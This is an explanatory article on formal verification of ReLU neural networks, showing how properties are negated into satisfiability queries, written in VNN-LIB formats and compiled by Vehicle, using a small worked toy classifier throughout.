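# Verifying neural networks by searching for violations: negated output conditions and satisfiability queries

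## Networks, input regions and the question a verifier answers

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given region. Testing cannot prove this, because the region usually contains infinitely many inputs and a test run covers only finitely many. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region or to find an input that violates it. The claim that the condition holds throughout the region is called the property.

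One of the first realistic cases was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers built a prototype from 45 small networks that take in the speed and course of two aircraft and issue an advisory to hold course or turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, including that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. This property specifies a region of inputs ("far enough away") and a condition on the outputs ("clear of conflict").

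### The network as a function

A feed-forward network with n inputs and m outputs is a function f that turns a list of n real numbers into a list of m real numbers. Each layer takes the numbers x from the layer before, computes the weighted sums z = Wx + b, where training has set the matrix W and the vector b, and applies an activation function to each entry of z. Most verification work deals with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output layer normally has no activation function.

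A ReLU has two phases. In the active phase z is at least 0 and the output equals z; in the inactive phase z is negative and the output is 0. The unit is linear within each phase, so once the phase of every ReLU is known, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The difficulty is that n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of phases, each with its own formula. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2^300 has 91 digits. Most of those combinations never occur on a small input region, but Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is therefore fast on all instances, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

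A classifier has one output per class, a raw score called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit (the argmax rule). Many classifiers also use softmax to convert logits into percentages, but softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so it does not change the prediction. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, notes that developers often remove the softmax nodes before they deploy a network, and leaves them out of the verification problem.

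### A network small enough to check by hand

The following toy network has two inputs, two ReLUs and three classes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y1 = h1 + h2, y2 = 2·h1 − 0.5, y3 = 2·h2 − 1

On the input (1, 0) both sums equal 1, so h1 = h2 = 1 and the logits are (2, 1.5, 1). The network predicts class 1.

Both ReLUs are active wherever x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at least 0. There the network is a single linear piece, with y1 = 2·x1, y2 = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 0.5 and y3 = 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1. What matters for the prediction is the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of a competing class:

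y1 − y2 = 0.5 − 2·x2

y1 − y3 = 1 + 2·x2

As long as both ReLUs stay active, x1 cancels out of both margins. Raising x2 helps class 2, and lowering it helps class 3.

How far that holds depends on the input region P, which is usually a box around a reference input. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard form for robustness, which contains all inputs whose coordinates each differ from the reference input's by at most a radius ε. For an image, this lets every pixel change a little, independently of the others. For the toy network, the box of radius r around (1, 0) contains the points with x1 between 1 − r and 1 + r and x2 between −r and r. The smallest value of both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 over that box is 1 − 2r, so both ReLUs stay active and the two margin formulas stay exact up to radius 0.5. At exactly 0.5,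 the corner (0.5, −0.5) gives x1 + x2 = 0, but the formulas still hold because both phases output 0 there.

### Linear inequalities and satisfiability

An atom is a single linear inequality, such as x2 ≤ 0.2 or y1 − y2 ≤ 0. A polytope is the set of points where one or more atoms all hold. The box of radius 0.2 is a polytope with four atoms, two for each input. In verification, a polytope may also be unbounded, such as the set of outputs with y2 ≥ y1, which has a single atom.

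Besides the input set P, the verifier needs an unsafe set Q, which contains exactly the outputs that violate the property. It then checks whether the network maps any input in P to an output in Q. Such an input is a counterexample. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) give this definition in its current form in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, with linear constraints describing both sets.

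A formula is satisfiable (SAT) if some choice of values for its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if no choice does. A query is a formula whose variables are the inputs, hidden values and outputs of the network. It requires that the input lie in P, that the values in every layer be computed correctly, and that the output lie in Q. Suppose the property of the toy network is that class 1 always scores higher than class 2. The unsafe set Q is then y2 ≥ y1. At radius 0.4 the query is satisfiable, because the input (1, 0.4) gives the logits (2, 2.3, 0.2). At radius 0.2 it is unsatisfiable, because the margin 0.5 − 2·x2 never drops below 0.1. A SAT result therefore means that some input violates the property, while an UNSAT result proves that the property holds throughout P.

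Verifiers read such queries from files in the standard VNN-LIB format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in the older version of the format. A few lines set the range of each input, and the last line is a single atom asserting that the first output is at most the second. The file does not contain the network, which the verifier loads separately.

### Sound and complete answers

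A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Definitions of completeness vary slightly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a complete algorithm as one that recognises every true property as true. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of PyRAT claim that for ReLU networks their verifier "will always give a true or false result given enough time".

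The condition about time matters in practice because a complete verifier can still reach its time limit without returning an answer. The scoring rules of VNN-COMP, the annual competition of verifiers, reflect how much more seriously the field treats a wrong answer than a timeout. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150.

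Bound propagation is the main source of fast, sound proofs. It starts from the bounds of the input box and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each neuron, layer by layer. Interval arithmetic, its simplest form, passes on only these two numbers. For the toy network at radius 0.2, both sums lie between 0.6 and 1.4, and so do h1 and h2. Since y1 − y2 equals h2 − h1 + 0.5, the margin is at least 0.6 − 1.4 + 0.5 = −0.3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the margin is positive, although the real minimum is 0.1. It is loose because interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as independent, when both depend on the same x1. Linear bound propagation carries formulas in the inputs instead of numbers, and here it recovers 0.5 − 2·x2 and so the exact minimum of 0.1. It loses precision when a ReLU is unstable, meaning that its sum z can be negative or positive within the region. If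 z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, Ehlers's relaxation replaces the bent ReLU line with a triangle, in which the output is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). In a box of radius 1 around (1, 0), x1 + x2 ranges from −1 to 3, and at z = 0 the triangle allows any output up to 0.75 where the true one is 0. In a deep network this slack can accumulate until the final bound proves nothing, and the verifier has to answer "don't know", as *FAME* (2026) describes it.

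Branch and bound splits each undecided case into smaller subproblems, bounds each one, discards those that the bounds prove, and splits the rest again. It stops when no subproblems remain, which proves the property, or when it finds a counterexample. The verifier can split the input region into smaller boxes. For the toy network at radius 0.2, dividing the range of x1 into five slices of width 0.08 raises the interval bound on y1 − y2 from −0.3 to 0.02 on every slice, which completes the proof. The verifier can also split on a neuron, treating an unstable ReLU as active in one subproblem and inactive in the other. Elsaleh and colleagues describe the result as a tree in which each branch fixes one more phase. Once every phase on a branch is fixed, no triangle relaxations are left, so a linear programming solver, a standard tool for systems of linear inequalities, can decide that branch exactly.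 This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic, though the tree may grow to 2^n leaves in the worst case. Splitting on a neuron does not automatically tighten the bounds. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that plain linear bound propagation cannot pass the new phase constraint on to other neurons, and that the β-CROWN method solves this by adding the constraint to the bounds with an adjustable multiplier. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines GPU-based linear bound propagation with branch and bound, took first place at VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026.

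### Where the query form comes from

Researchers posed verification as a satisfiability question before 2016, but only for tiny networks. Katz and colleagues reported that earlier dedicated tools could handle at most a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Three pieces of work from 2016 and 2017 established the current form of the approach.

Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for systems of linear inequalities. They encode the network and the property as a single conjunction of linear atoms and ReLU constraints, and the algorithm searches for values that satisfy all of them. It sets the ReLU constraints aside at first, then repairs any that are violated, and splits on a ReLU only when repair does not work.

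Ehlers states the problem in almost the same form used today: given a network and a set of linear constraints over its inputs and outputs, the task is to find values that satisfy the constraints and agree with the network, or to conclude that none exist. His tool, Planet, uses a satisfiability solver to choose ReLU phases and a linear programming solver to check whether the choices so far are still possible. Bunel and colleagues later showed that Reluplex and Planet are both special cases of branch and bound.

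*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) studies image classifiers. It calls a single decision safe if no allowed change to the image, within a region where a person would see the same thing, alters the predicted class. Verification then becomes a search for an image that does alter it. The search covers the region exhaustively in discrete steps, but it is guaranteed to find any violation only if those steps are minimal, meaning that no undetected change of class can occur between two neighbouring points. This assumption is reasonable for images with whole-number pixel values, but much stronger for a region of real numbers like the toy network's box.

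According to Bunel and colleagues, Reluplex and Planet both take a property to prove and search for a counterexample to it. They caution that failing to find a counterexample is not enough. The verifier must show that none can exist, which distinguishes verification from testing.

### Two meanings of Q

Authors now commonly write a query as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P the condition on inputs and Q the condition on outputs, but they disagree on what Q means. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, use Q for the negation of the desired property, so UNSAT means the property holds. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, use Q for the desired condition itself, and say that the query "holds" if every input that meets P has an output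 that meets Q. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) follows the first convention and *MUC-G4* (2025) the second. The use of P also varies, since Bunel and colleagues use it for the desired condition on the outputs.

Confusing the two conventions can produce a wrong verdict. Suppose Q is y1 > y2 for the toy network at radius 0.2. Under the convention of Afzal and colleagues, the query holds because class 1 scores higher than class 2 everywhere in the box. A verifier that follows Elboher and colleagues would search for an input with y1 > y2, immediately find the reference input (1, 0), and report SAT, wrongly treating the network's correct behaviour as a violation.

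VNN-COMP uses the same convention as Elboher and colleagues. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's organisers interpret each specification as the definition of a counterexample, so a tool proves a property by showing that its specification is unsatisfiable. From here on, Q always means the unsafe set, even where the paper under discussion uses the letter for the desired condition.

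## Negating a property and writing it as a query

We get the unsafe set Q by negating the property. Let R be the condition that every acceptable output meets, so the property is "for every x in P, R(f(x))". This is false exactly when some input in P gives an output that does not meet R, so Q is the set of outputs that do not meet R.

1. The property: for every x, if x is in P, then R(f(x)).
2. The property fails: it is not true that for every x, if x is in P, then R(f(x)).
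3. There is an x for which "if x is in P, then R(f(x))" is false.
4. There is an x such that x is in P and R(f(x)) is false.

Line 3 follows from line 2 because a "for every" claim is false exactly when it has an exception. Line 4 follows from line 3 because an if-then statement is false only when its condition holds and its conclusion does not. Both steps also work backwards, so line 4 is true exactly when the property is false. Line 4 is the query, and Q is the set of outputs for which R is false. The derivation does not change the condition "x is in P".

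A verifier cannot yet read "R(f(x)) is false". The grammar that Roy and colleagues give for VNN-LIB has "and", "or" and comparisons but no "not", so whoever writes the query must move the negation inward until it disappears into the atoms. De Morgan's laws and the rules for inequalities do this:

- not (A and B) becomes (not A) or (not B)
- not (A or B) becomes (not A) and (not B)
- not (a ≥ b) becomes a < b, and not (a ≤ b) becomes a > b

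A two-sided bound on the toy network requires the logit y1 to lie between 1.5 and 2.5 for every input in the box of radius 0.2. The output condition R is "y1 ≥ 1.5 and y1 ≤ 2.5". Its negation is "not (y1 ≥ 1.5) or not (y1 ≤ 2.5)", which simplifies to "y1 < 1.5 or y1 > 2.5". The unsafe set therefore has two separate pieces, one below the interval of acceptable outputs and one above it. Since y1 = 2·x1 on this box, y1 stays between 1.6 and 2.4, so neither piece is reachable and the query is unsatisfiable. At radius 0.3, the input (0.7, 0) gives y1 = 1.4, which lies in the lower piece, so the property fails. The negation also makes both inequalities strict, which matters only for outputs exactly on the boundary.

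### What SAT, UNSAT and a timeout establish

A SAT answer comes with an input that anyone can check without trusting the verifier, by running the network on it once and confirming that the input lies in P and the output in Q. When one tool in VNN-COMP reports a violation and another reports a proof, the organisers accept the violation only if the first tool supplies a valid counterexample, although rounding makes validity hard to define near the boundary. One counterexample disproves the property, but it does not show how common violations are. At radius 0.26, the toy network violates the property only where x2 is at least 0.25, which is about 2% of the box.

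An UNSAT answer covers every input in P, so no number of test runs can confirm it. A hundred random inputs from that same box would miss the failing slice about one time in seven. The answer's reliability therefore depends on the verifier's reasoning. SobolBox, which entered VNN-COMP 2026, relies on sampling instead. It samples inputs, refines the most promising ones by optimisation, and reports UNSAT if the output range it has found excludes a violation. In Ladner and colleagues, its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", because a range found by trying inputs may be narrower than the true one. Bound propagation produces ranges that always contain the true one, though they may be too wide. Some verifiers also produce a proof certificate, which a separate program can check.

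A timeout establishes nothing about the property. It is not even weak evidence of safety, because search time depends partly on how close the network comes to violating the property. *Verifying a specification*, a page in the manual for the property-writing language Vehicle, warns that verifiers take longest on queries near the boundary between satisfiable and unsatisfiable. A property that fails only in a tiny part of P can therefore time out as easily as one that barely holds. Timeouts are common on hard networks. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 ended without an answer. On one of the six networks the share was 14.33%.

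### How the negation goes wrong

A mistake in writing a query can make the verifier return a definite answer to a different question. The simplest mistake is to submit the property without negating it. For a region that contains at least one input, the answers to the negated and unnegated queries compare as follows.

| The property holds for | Correct query | Un-negated query |
|---|---|---|
| every input in P | UNSAT | SAT |
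| some inputs in P | SAT | SAT |
| no input in P | SAT | UNSAT |

The mistake is dangerous in the bottom row, where a false property appears to be proved. Suppose the property is that y3 is at least 2 throughout the box of radius 0.2. It is false for every input in the box, because y3 = 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1 never exceeds 1.8 there. Given the un-negated query, the solver searches for an input with y3 ≥ 2, finds none and returns UNSAT, which the user reads as a proof. In the middle row, both queries return SAT, so the result alone doesn't reveal the mistake. The user can still detect it by running the network on the returned input and checking the output against the original property, which the supposed counterexample will satisfy.

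Another mistake is to negate the input region as well as the output condition. If the property is written as "x is in P and R(f(x))", De Morgan's law gives "x is not in P or R(f(x)) is false", which every input outside the box satisfies. For the toy network, the verifier could return (5, 0), where the logits are (10, 9.5, 9) and the network correctly predicts class 1. If someone negates both parts but keeps the "and", the verifier searches only outside P. The property y1 > y2 is true at radius 0.2, yet this query is satisfiable because (1, 0.4) lies outside the box and violates the condition. The error can also produce a false proof. Suppose the network only receives inputs from the box of radius 0.4, the query includes that range as a constraint, and P is the whole range. Negating P leaves nothing to search, so the verifier returns UNSAT, although (1, 0.4) is a real violation inside P.

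The last mistake makes the input region empty, though the logic is correct. If the author swaps the bounds on x1 and writes x1 ≥ 1.2 and x1 ≤ 0.8, no input satisfies both. Every query over this region is then unsatisfiable, whatever the network and unsafe set, so even the property that y1 is greater than 1,000 is reported as proved. This result is correct, because under the semantics of Roy and colleagues a query is satisfiable only if some input satisfies all of its assertions at once. The property is vacuously true, meaning that it holds for every input in P because P has none. Mixed units can also make the region empty, for example when one line bounds a distance in metres and another bounds the same input after scaling to the range from −1 to 1.

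A quick way to check whether the input region P is empty is to delete the output condition and run the query again. Any input in P satisfies the new query, so an UNSAT answer means that P is empty. For a box around a reference input, it is enough to check that the reference input meets every bound.

### Which properties fit the search

The derivation works for any property that consists of a single "for every" followed by a condition without further quantifiers. Existence properties can also be written as queries, without negation. For example, to show that some input in the box of radius 0.2 makes y1 exceed 2.3, the user submits that statement as the query. The answer SAT, with the input (1.2, 0), proves the property.

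A "for every" property can also cover two inputs at once. The standard example is monotonicity, which requires that the output not fall when one input rises and the others stay fixed. To check that raising x1 never lowers y1 in the toy network, we negate the claim and search for two inputs x and x′ in P with x1 ≤ x1′, x2 = x2′ and y1 > y1′. On the box of radius 0.2, y1 equals 2·x1, so y1 > y1′ would require x1 > x1′, and the query is unsatisfiable. The claim that raising x2 never lowers y3 is false, because the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) give y3 = 1 and y3 = 0.8.

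Global robustness also relates two runs. It requires that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other get the same class, whereas local robustness, the usual kind, fixes one of the two inputs as a reference. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) verify such properties by self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats the two inputs as one longer input. A counterexample is then a pair of runs. Self-composition doubles the size of the network, so a query about two runs of an ACAS Xu network involves 600 ReLUs instead of 300.

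In this form, global robustness is too strong to be useful. Any network that predicts more than one class on a connected region has a decision boundary there, and two inputs just on either side of it get different classes. The toy network changes from class 1 to class 2 at x2 = 0.25, so (1, 0.24) and (1, 0.26) violate the property for ε = 0.02, and closer pairs violate it for any smaller ε. Athavale and colleagues therefore apply the requirement only to pairs in which the network's confidence on at least one input is above a threshold κ. Confidence here is the highest softmax percentage. The toy network's confidence is about 45% on one input of the pair above and 46% on the other, so with κ at 50% the pair no longer counts as a violation. The negated property is still a search for two close inputs with different classes, but now at least one must be above the threshold. The verifiers they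 built on did not support the softmax function, so they replaced it with linear bounds that are guaranteed to contain it. They used the same method to define fairness, by comparing people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as age but are otherwise similar.

A property of the form "for every x there is a y" cannot be written as a satisfiability query. Suppose the toy network's operator can correct x2 by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the property is that for every input in P some correction makes the network predict class 1. The negation is that for some input in P every correction fails. A query can search for the input, but it cannot express a condition on every correction. At radius 0.46 the input (1, 0.46) is a counterexample, because every correction leaves x2 at 0.26 or more, where class 2 scores higher than class 1. Running the network on (1, 0.46) does not show this, because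 the operator has infinitely many possible corrections, and ruling them all out is itself a verification problem.

The manual's example of the same kind is the claim that every output value y has some input x with f(x) = y. The manual also warns that the alternation can be hidden. If a property written only with "for all" has a "not" between two of them, the second "for all" becomes "there is", so the property alternates. A property may still contain both kinds of quantifier if neither lies inside the other. For example, "Every input scores at least 0.5, and some input scores at least 0.75" splits into two separate searches.

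Properties can also fall outside the form because of their arithmetic. Vehicle rejects a condition such as x·x > 2 on an input because it is not linear. Users often work around such limits by adding layers to the network that do the calculation.

### The file for the running example

At VNN-COMP the specification file defines the counterexample, so its author must do the negation before writing it. The rules in Ladner and colleagues spell out the consequence for robustness: the file must state it as a disjunction in which any of the other classes wins. For the toy network, class 1 keeps its lead if y1 > y2 and y1 > y3, and the negation is y2 ≥ y1 or y3 ≥ y1. In VNN-LIB 1.0 the query at radius 0.2 looks like this:

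```
; input box of radius 0.2 around (1, 0)
(assert (and (<= 0.8 X0) (<= X0 1.2)))
(assert (and (<= -0.2 X1) (<= X1 0.2)))

; class 2 or class 3 scores at least as high as class 1
(assert (or (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2)))
```

The format places each operator before its arguments, so `(<= Y0 Y1)` means Y0 ≤ Y1. X variables are inputs and Y variables are outputs, and indices start at 0, so X0 is x1 and Y0 is y1. A verifier should return UNSAT, because the smallest margins on this box are 0.1 over class 2 and 0.6 over class 3. If the bounds are changed to radius 0.4, the query is satisfiable, and (1, 0.4) is one counterexample.

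Separate assertions must all hold at once. Listing the competing classes on separate lines, as `(assert (<= Y0 Y1))` and `(assert (<= Y0 Y2))`, is an easy mistake, because it means "and" instead of "or". The verifier then looks for an input on which both competitors score at least as high as class 1. At radius 0.4, that would need x2 to be at least 0.25 and at most −0.5, so the verifier returns UNSAT and misses the real violation at (1, 0.4).

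The competition's files may also combine "or" and "and" in the input constraints, so one file can cover several boxes. A counterexample in any of them is enough to make the result SAT.

### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

Version 1.0 became the common format without a precise definition, and Roy and colleagues list four resulting faults. It had no formal syntax, so verifier developers implemented incompatible variants, and Ladner and colleagues report that each team had to write its own parser. It could express only one network with one input and one output. It had no types, so a file could not specify whether the network's numbers were floating-point values, as in the deployed program, or exact real numbers, as in most verifiers' mathematics. It also had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem, without which nobody can prove that a verifier answers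 its queries correctly.

The most visible limit in practice was the restriction to one network. To state a property involving two runs of a network, users merged two copies of it into a single file in ONNX, the standard format for storing networks. This prevented verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies, and the file they checked was not the one the deployed system ran.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, December 2025) announces that the new version comes with a formal grammar, a formal semantics, parsers for several programming languages and a standard command line for calling verifiers. Daggitt reports that the parsers run between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. The accompanying paper by Roy and colleagues followed in 2026.

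A 2.0 file starts with a version line, then declares one or more networks, then lists assertions. The robustness query for the toy network becomes:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.8) (<= X[0] 1.2)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.2) (<= X[1] 0.2)))
(assert (or (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])))
```

The numbers in square brackets after the type give the shape of the input and output, here two input values and three output values. The type `real` explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, even though the result may then be wrong for the network as it runs. A type such as `float32` makes the query about 32-bit floating-point values instead. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, so a parser can reject a file that compares an integer output with 0.5, a kind of mistake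 that used to reach the verifier.

The declaration describes only the network's interface. The user links the name `toy` to an ONNX file when calling the verifier, so re-exporting the network with different internal names does not break the query. Because ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing, Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB in terms of what they call a network theory, a short list of what any model format must supply: its number types, its models, a way to refer to values inside a model, and the function that each model computes. A new ONNX release therefore requires a new network theory but no new version of VNN-LIB. They checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a program for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check.

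Several declarations in one file make two-run properties direct to write. This is the monotonicity query for the toy network, which searches for a case in which raising x1 lowers y1:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.8) (<= X[0] 1.2) (>= X[1] -0.2) (<= X[1] 0.2)))
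(assert (and (>= V[0] 0.8) (<= V[0] 1.2) (>= V[1] -0.2) (<= V[1] 0.2)))
(assert (and (<= X[0] V[0]) (== X[1] V[1])))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The line `(equal-to f)` requires both names to refer to the same model file, so a verifier can reuse bounds from one copy on the other. The `isomorphic-to` declaration covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Version 2.0 also lets a query constrain values in hidden layers and lets a network have several outputs and several inputs, such as an image and a list of measurements.

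VNN-COMP 2026 was the first edition to use version 2.0. All 24 regular-track benchmarks came in both formats, and developers used the 1.0 file when their tool could not handle a construct in the 2.0 file. Four of the six extended-track benchmarks existed only in 2.0: a non-linear adaptive cruise control problem, "isomorphic" and "monotonic" versions of ACAS Xu, and a "multimodal" problem called smart turn. Each of the four has 50 instances, for a total of 200 of the competition's 3,618. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these benchmarks, but the names match features that 1.0 lacked or supported only through workarounds. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, so α,β-CROWN's score of 600 in the extended track means that it had the highest score on all six.

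Tools may accept different files even when they share a grammar. Agate, a new entrant, used its own parser, which could not yet read strict inequalities. The organisers plan to move entirely to version 2.0 next year.

### Compiling one property into many queries

A user who writes queries by hand must negate the property, convert units and do the bookkeeping. Vehicle automates these tasks. Users write the property with "forall", "exists", "and", "or" and "not", much as they would on paper, and a compiler produces the queries. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, by Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, describes how the compiler works.

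When the compiler reaches a "forall", it negates the body, treats the result as an "exists", and records that it must reverse the answer afterwards. It then pushes each "not" inward by De Morgan's laws until only comparisons remain. For example, "not (x ≥ 7 and y < 3)" becomes "x < 7 or y ≥ 3". If it finds a "forall" inside an "exists" after this step, it stops with an error because the property alternates quantifiers.

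The compiler then has to remove the user's own variables, since VNN-LIB allows only the inputs, outputs and declared hidden values of networks. Suppose the toy network's first input is a speed divided by 100, and the user wants to state the property in metres per second: for every speed s from 80 to 120, some condition holds on f(s/100, x2). The compiler introduces a network input X0 = s/100, solves for s = 100·X0, and replaces s everywhere, so the bounds become 0.8 ≤ X0 ≤ 1.2. This removes one common source of empty regions, because the user doesn't convert units by hand. The compiler can accept only those conversions that its equation solver can solve for the user's variable.

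Doing this one number at a time would be slow, because even a small image has hundreds of inputs and the time to solve a general system of linear equations grows with the cube of its size. The compiler therefore solves for a whole image at once where it can, and splits it into rows and single pixels only when it must. This way, compile time for robustness and monotonicity properties grew in proportion to the number of inputs, from 100 up to 6,000. Without it, compile time soon became impractical for robustness, even on fairly small networks. The compiler also removes duplicate runs of the network, since each one could multiply the verifier's work. For example, the condition "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" mentions the network twice but needs only one run.

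One property often becomes several queries, because many verifiers do not accept "or". For example, a toy property might require that y1 > y2 and y1 > y3 for every input in the box. Its negation contains "y2 ≥ y1 or y3 ≥ y1", which the compiler can split into two queries. The property holds only if both queries are unsatisfiable. According to the manual, an "and" under a "forall", an "or" under an "exists" and any "if" are likely to increase the number of queries. Daggitt and colleagues compiled the ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second.

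Vehicle saves a plan alongside the queries that records how to combine their answers into a verdict. The plan is needed because the same answer can count for or against the property, depending on the query. For example, the claim that class 1 beats class 2 on every input in the box of radius 0.2, and that some input there gives y1 above 2.3, is true if the verifier returns UNSAT for the first part and SAT for the second. Vehicle also translates any input the verifier finds back into the user's variables, so a counterexample about speed appears in metres per second. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of each network and dataset file with the results. A later check fails if any of those files has changed, because a proof about the old network does not carry over to the new one.

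## From "the prediction does not change" to a list of competing classes

The robustness file for the toy network ends with the condition "y2 ≥ y1 or y3 ≥ y1". That is the three-class case of a general form. A network with m classes predicts class c when m − 1 inequalities all hold:

y_c > y_t for every class t other than c

Local robustness requires this on every input in P, so the negated condition is:

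y_t ≥ y_c for at least one class t other than c

Q therefore has nine atoms for a classifier of the ten handwritten digits and 999 for a network with 1,000 classes. A single competitor is enough to violate the property, and because the atoms use ≥, a tie with class c counts as a violation.

### The picture in output space

Each atom y_t ≥ y_c defines a half-space, the set of outputs on one side of the plane where the two logits are equal. The outputs for which class c wins lie on the other side of all m − 1 planes. They form a convex cell, so if class c wins for two outputs, it also wins for every weighted average of them.

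Q, the rest of the output space, is not convex when there are three or more classes. On the toy network, the input (1, 0.9) gives the logits (2, 3.3, −0.8), so the network predicts class 2. The input (1, −0.9) gives (2, −0.3, 2.8), so it predicts class 3. Both outputs lie in Q, but the point halfway between them, (2, 1.5, 1), does not. It is the output for the reference input, which the network assigns to class 1.

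Atoms joined by "and" always describe a convex set. Q is not convex when there are more than two classes, so describing it requires an "or", which a verifier has to handle by taking the classes one at a time or all together. Moving the comparison into extra layers of the network simplifies the output condition, but the choice between classes then reappears in the phases of the new ReLUs. With only two classes, no "or" is needed because the negation is the single atom y2 ≥ y1.

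### Pairwise, targeted and untargeted queries

Papers use "robustness" for three different queries about the competing classes. In the table below, c is the class that should keep its lead, t is one chosen competitor, and a class that ties for the highest logit counts as predicted.

| Query | Unsafe set Q | Atoms | What UNSAT proves on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, for class t | y_t ≥ y_c | 1 | class t always scores below class c |
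| Targeted, for class t | y_t ≥ y_j for every other class j | m − 1, joined by "and" | the network never predicts class t |
| Untargeted | y_t ≥ y_c for some t other than c | m − 1, joined by "or" | the network always predicts class c |

The untargeted query also has a longer form. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) negates robustness as "the network predicts label 1, or label 2, and so on", with one entry for every label except the original. Each entry is a targeted condition with m − 1 atoms, so for ten classes the full formula has 81 atoms, while the competition's form has nine.

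The two forms describe the same set. Let H_t be the half-space y_t ≥ y_c, and let T_t be the set of outputs in which y_t is at least as large as every other logit.

1. T_t lies inside H_t, because y_t ≥ y_c is one of the inequalities that define T_t. The union of all the T sets therefore lies inside the union of all the H sets.
2. Take any output in H_s, for some competitor s. Among all classes other than c, let t be one with the highest logit. Then y_t ≥ y_s ≥ y_c, and y_t is also at least as high as every other competitor, so the output lies in T_t. The union of the H sets therefore lies inside the union of the T sets.

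Untargeted robustness therefore holds exactly when all m − 1 pairwise queries are unsatisfiable, and the verifier never needs the longer targeted conditions to check it. Katz and colleagues define a prediction with a strict >, so an output with a tie for the highest score has no label. Their formula excludes these ties but otherwise agrees with the shorter one.

The second step of the proof starts with class s and ends with class t, which may be a different class, so the equality holds for the unions and not for each class separately. Take the logits (5, 6, 7) with c = 1. Since 6 ≥ 5, this output satisfies the pairwise query for class 2, yet the network predicts class 3. The output lies in H_2 and T_3, but not in T_2. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "targeted robustness" for the guarantee that a network never maps a region to a given label. The formula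 they give to the verifier is pairwise, however, and they warn that a satisfying input need not have the target label as its highest score.

An UNSAT answer carries over from the pairwise to the targeted query, because T_t lies inside H_t. A SAT answer does not.

### What a targeted query costs

The toy network cannot show the gap between the two queries. Class 2 catches up with class 1 only if h1 ≥ h2 + 0.5, and class 3 only if h2 ≥ h1 + 1, so the two never do so together. Adding a fourth class with the logit y4 = 1.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 − 0.3 makes it visible. While both ReLUs are active, the margins are:

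y1 − y4 = 0.3 − x2

y2 − y4 = x2 − 0.2

At radius 0.4, the input (1, 0.4) gives the logits (2, 2.3, 0.2, 2.1). Class 4 scores higher than class 1, so the pairwise query for class 4 is satisfiable. The targeted query is unsatisfiable because class 4 could have the highest logit only if x2 were both at least 0.3 and at most 0.2, which is impossible.

Proving this takes more than a bound on one margin. Over the box, y1 − y4 falls to −0.1 and y2 − y4 falls to −0.6, so neither margin is always positive. Class 1 outscores class 4 in one part of the box, and class 2 outscores it in the other. The verifier can split the box at x2 = 0.25, and then on each side one of the margins is at least 0.05 throughout. It can also add the two margins, which always sum to 0.1, so at least one must be positive. A pairwise query, by contrast, needs only a positive lower bound on one margin.

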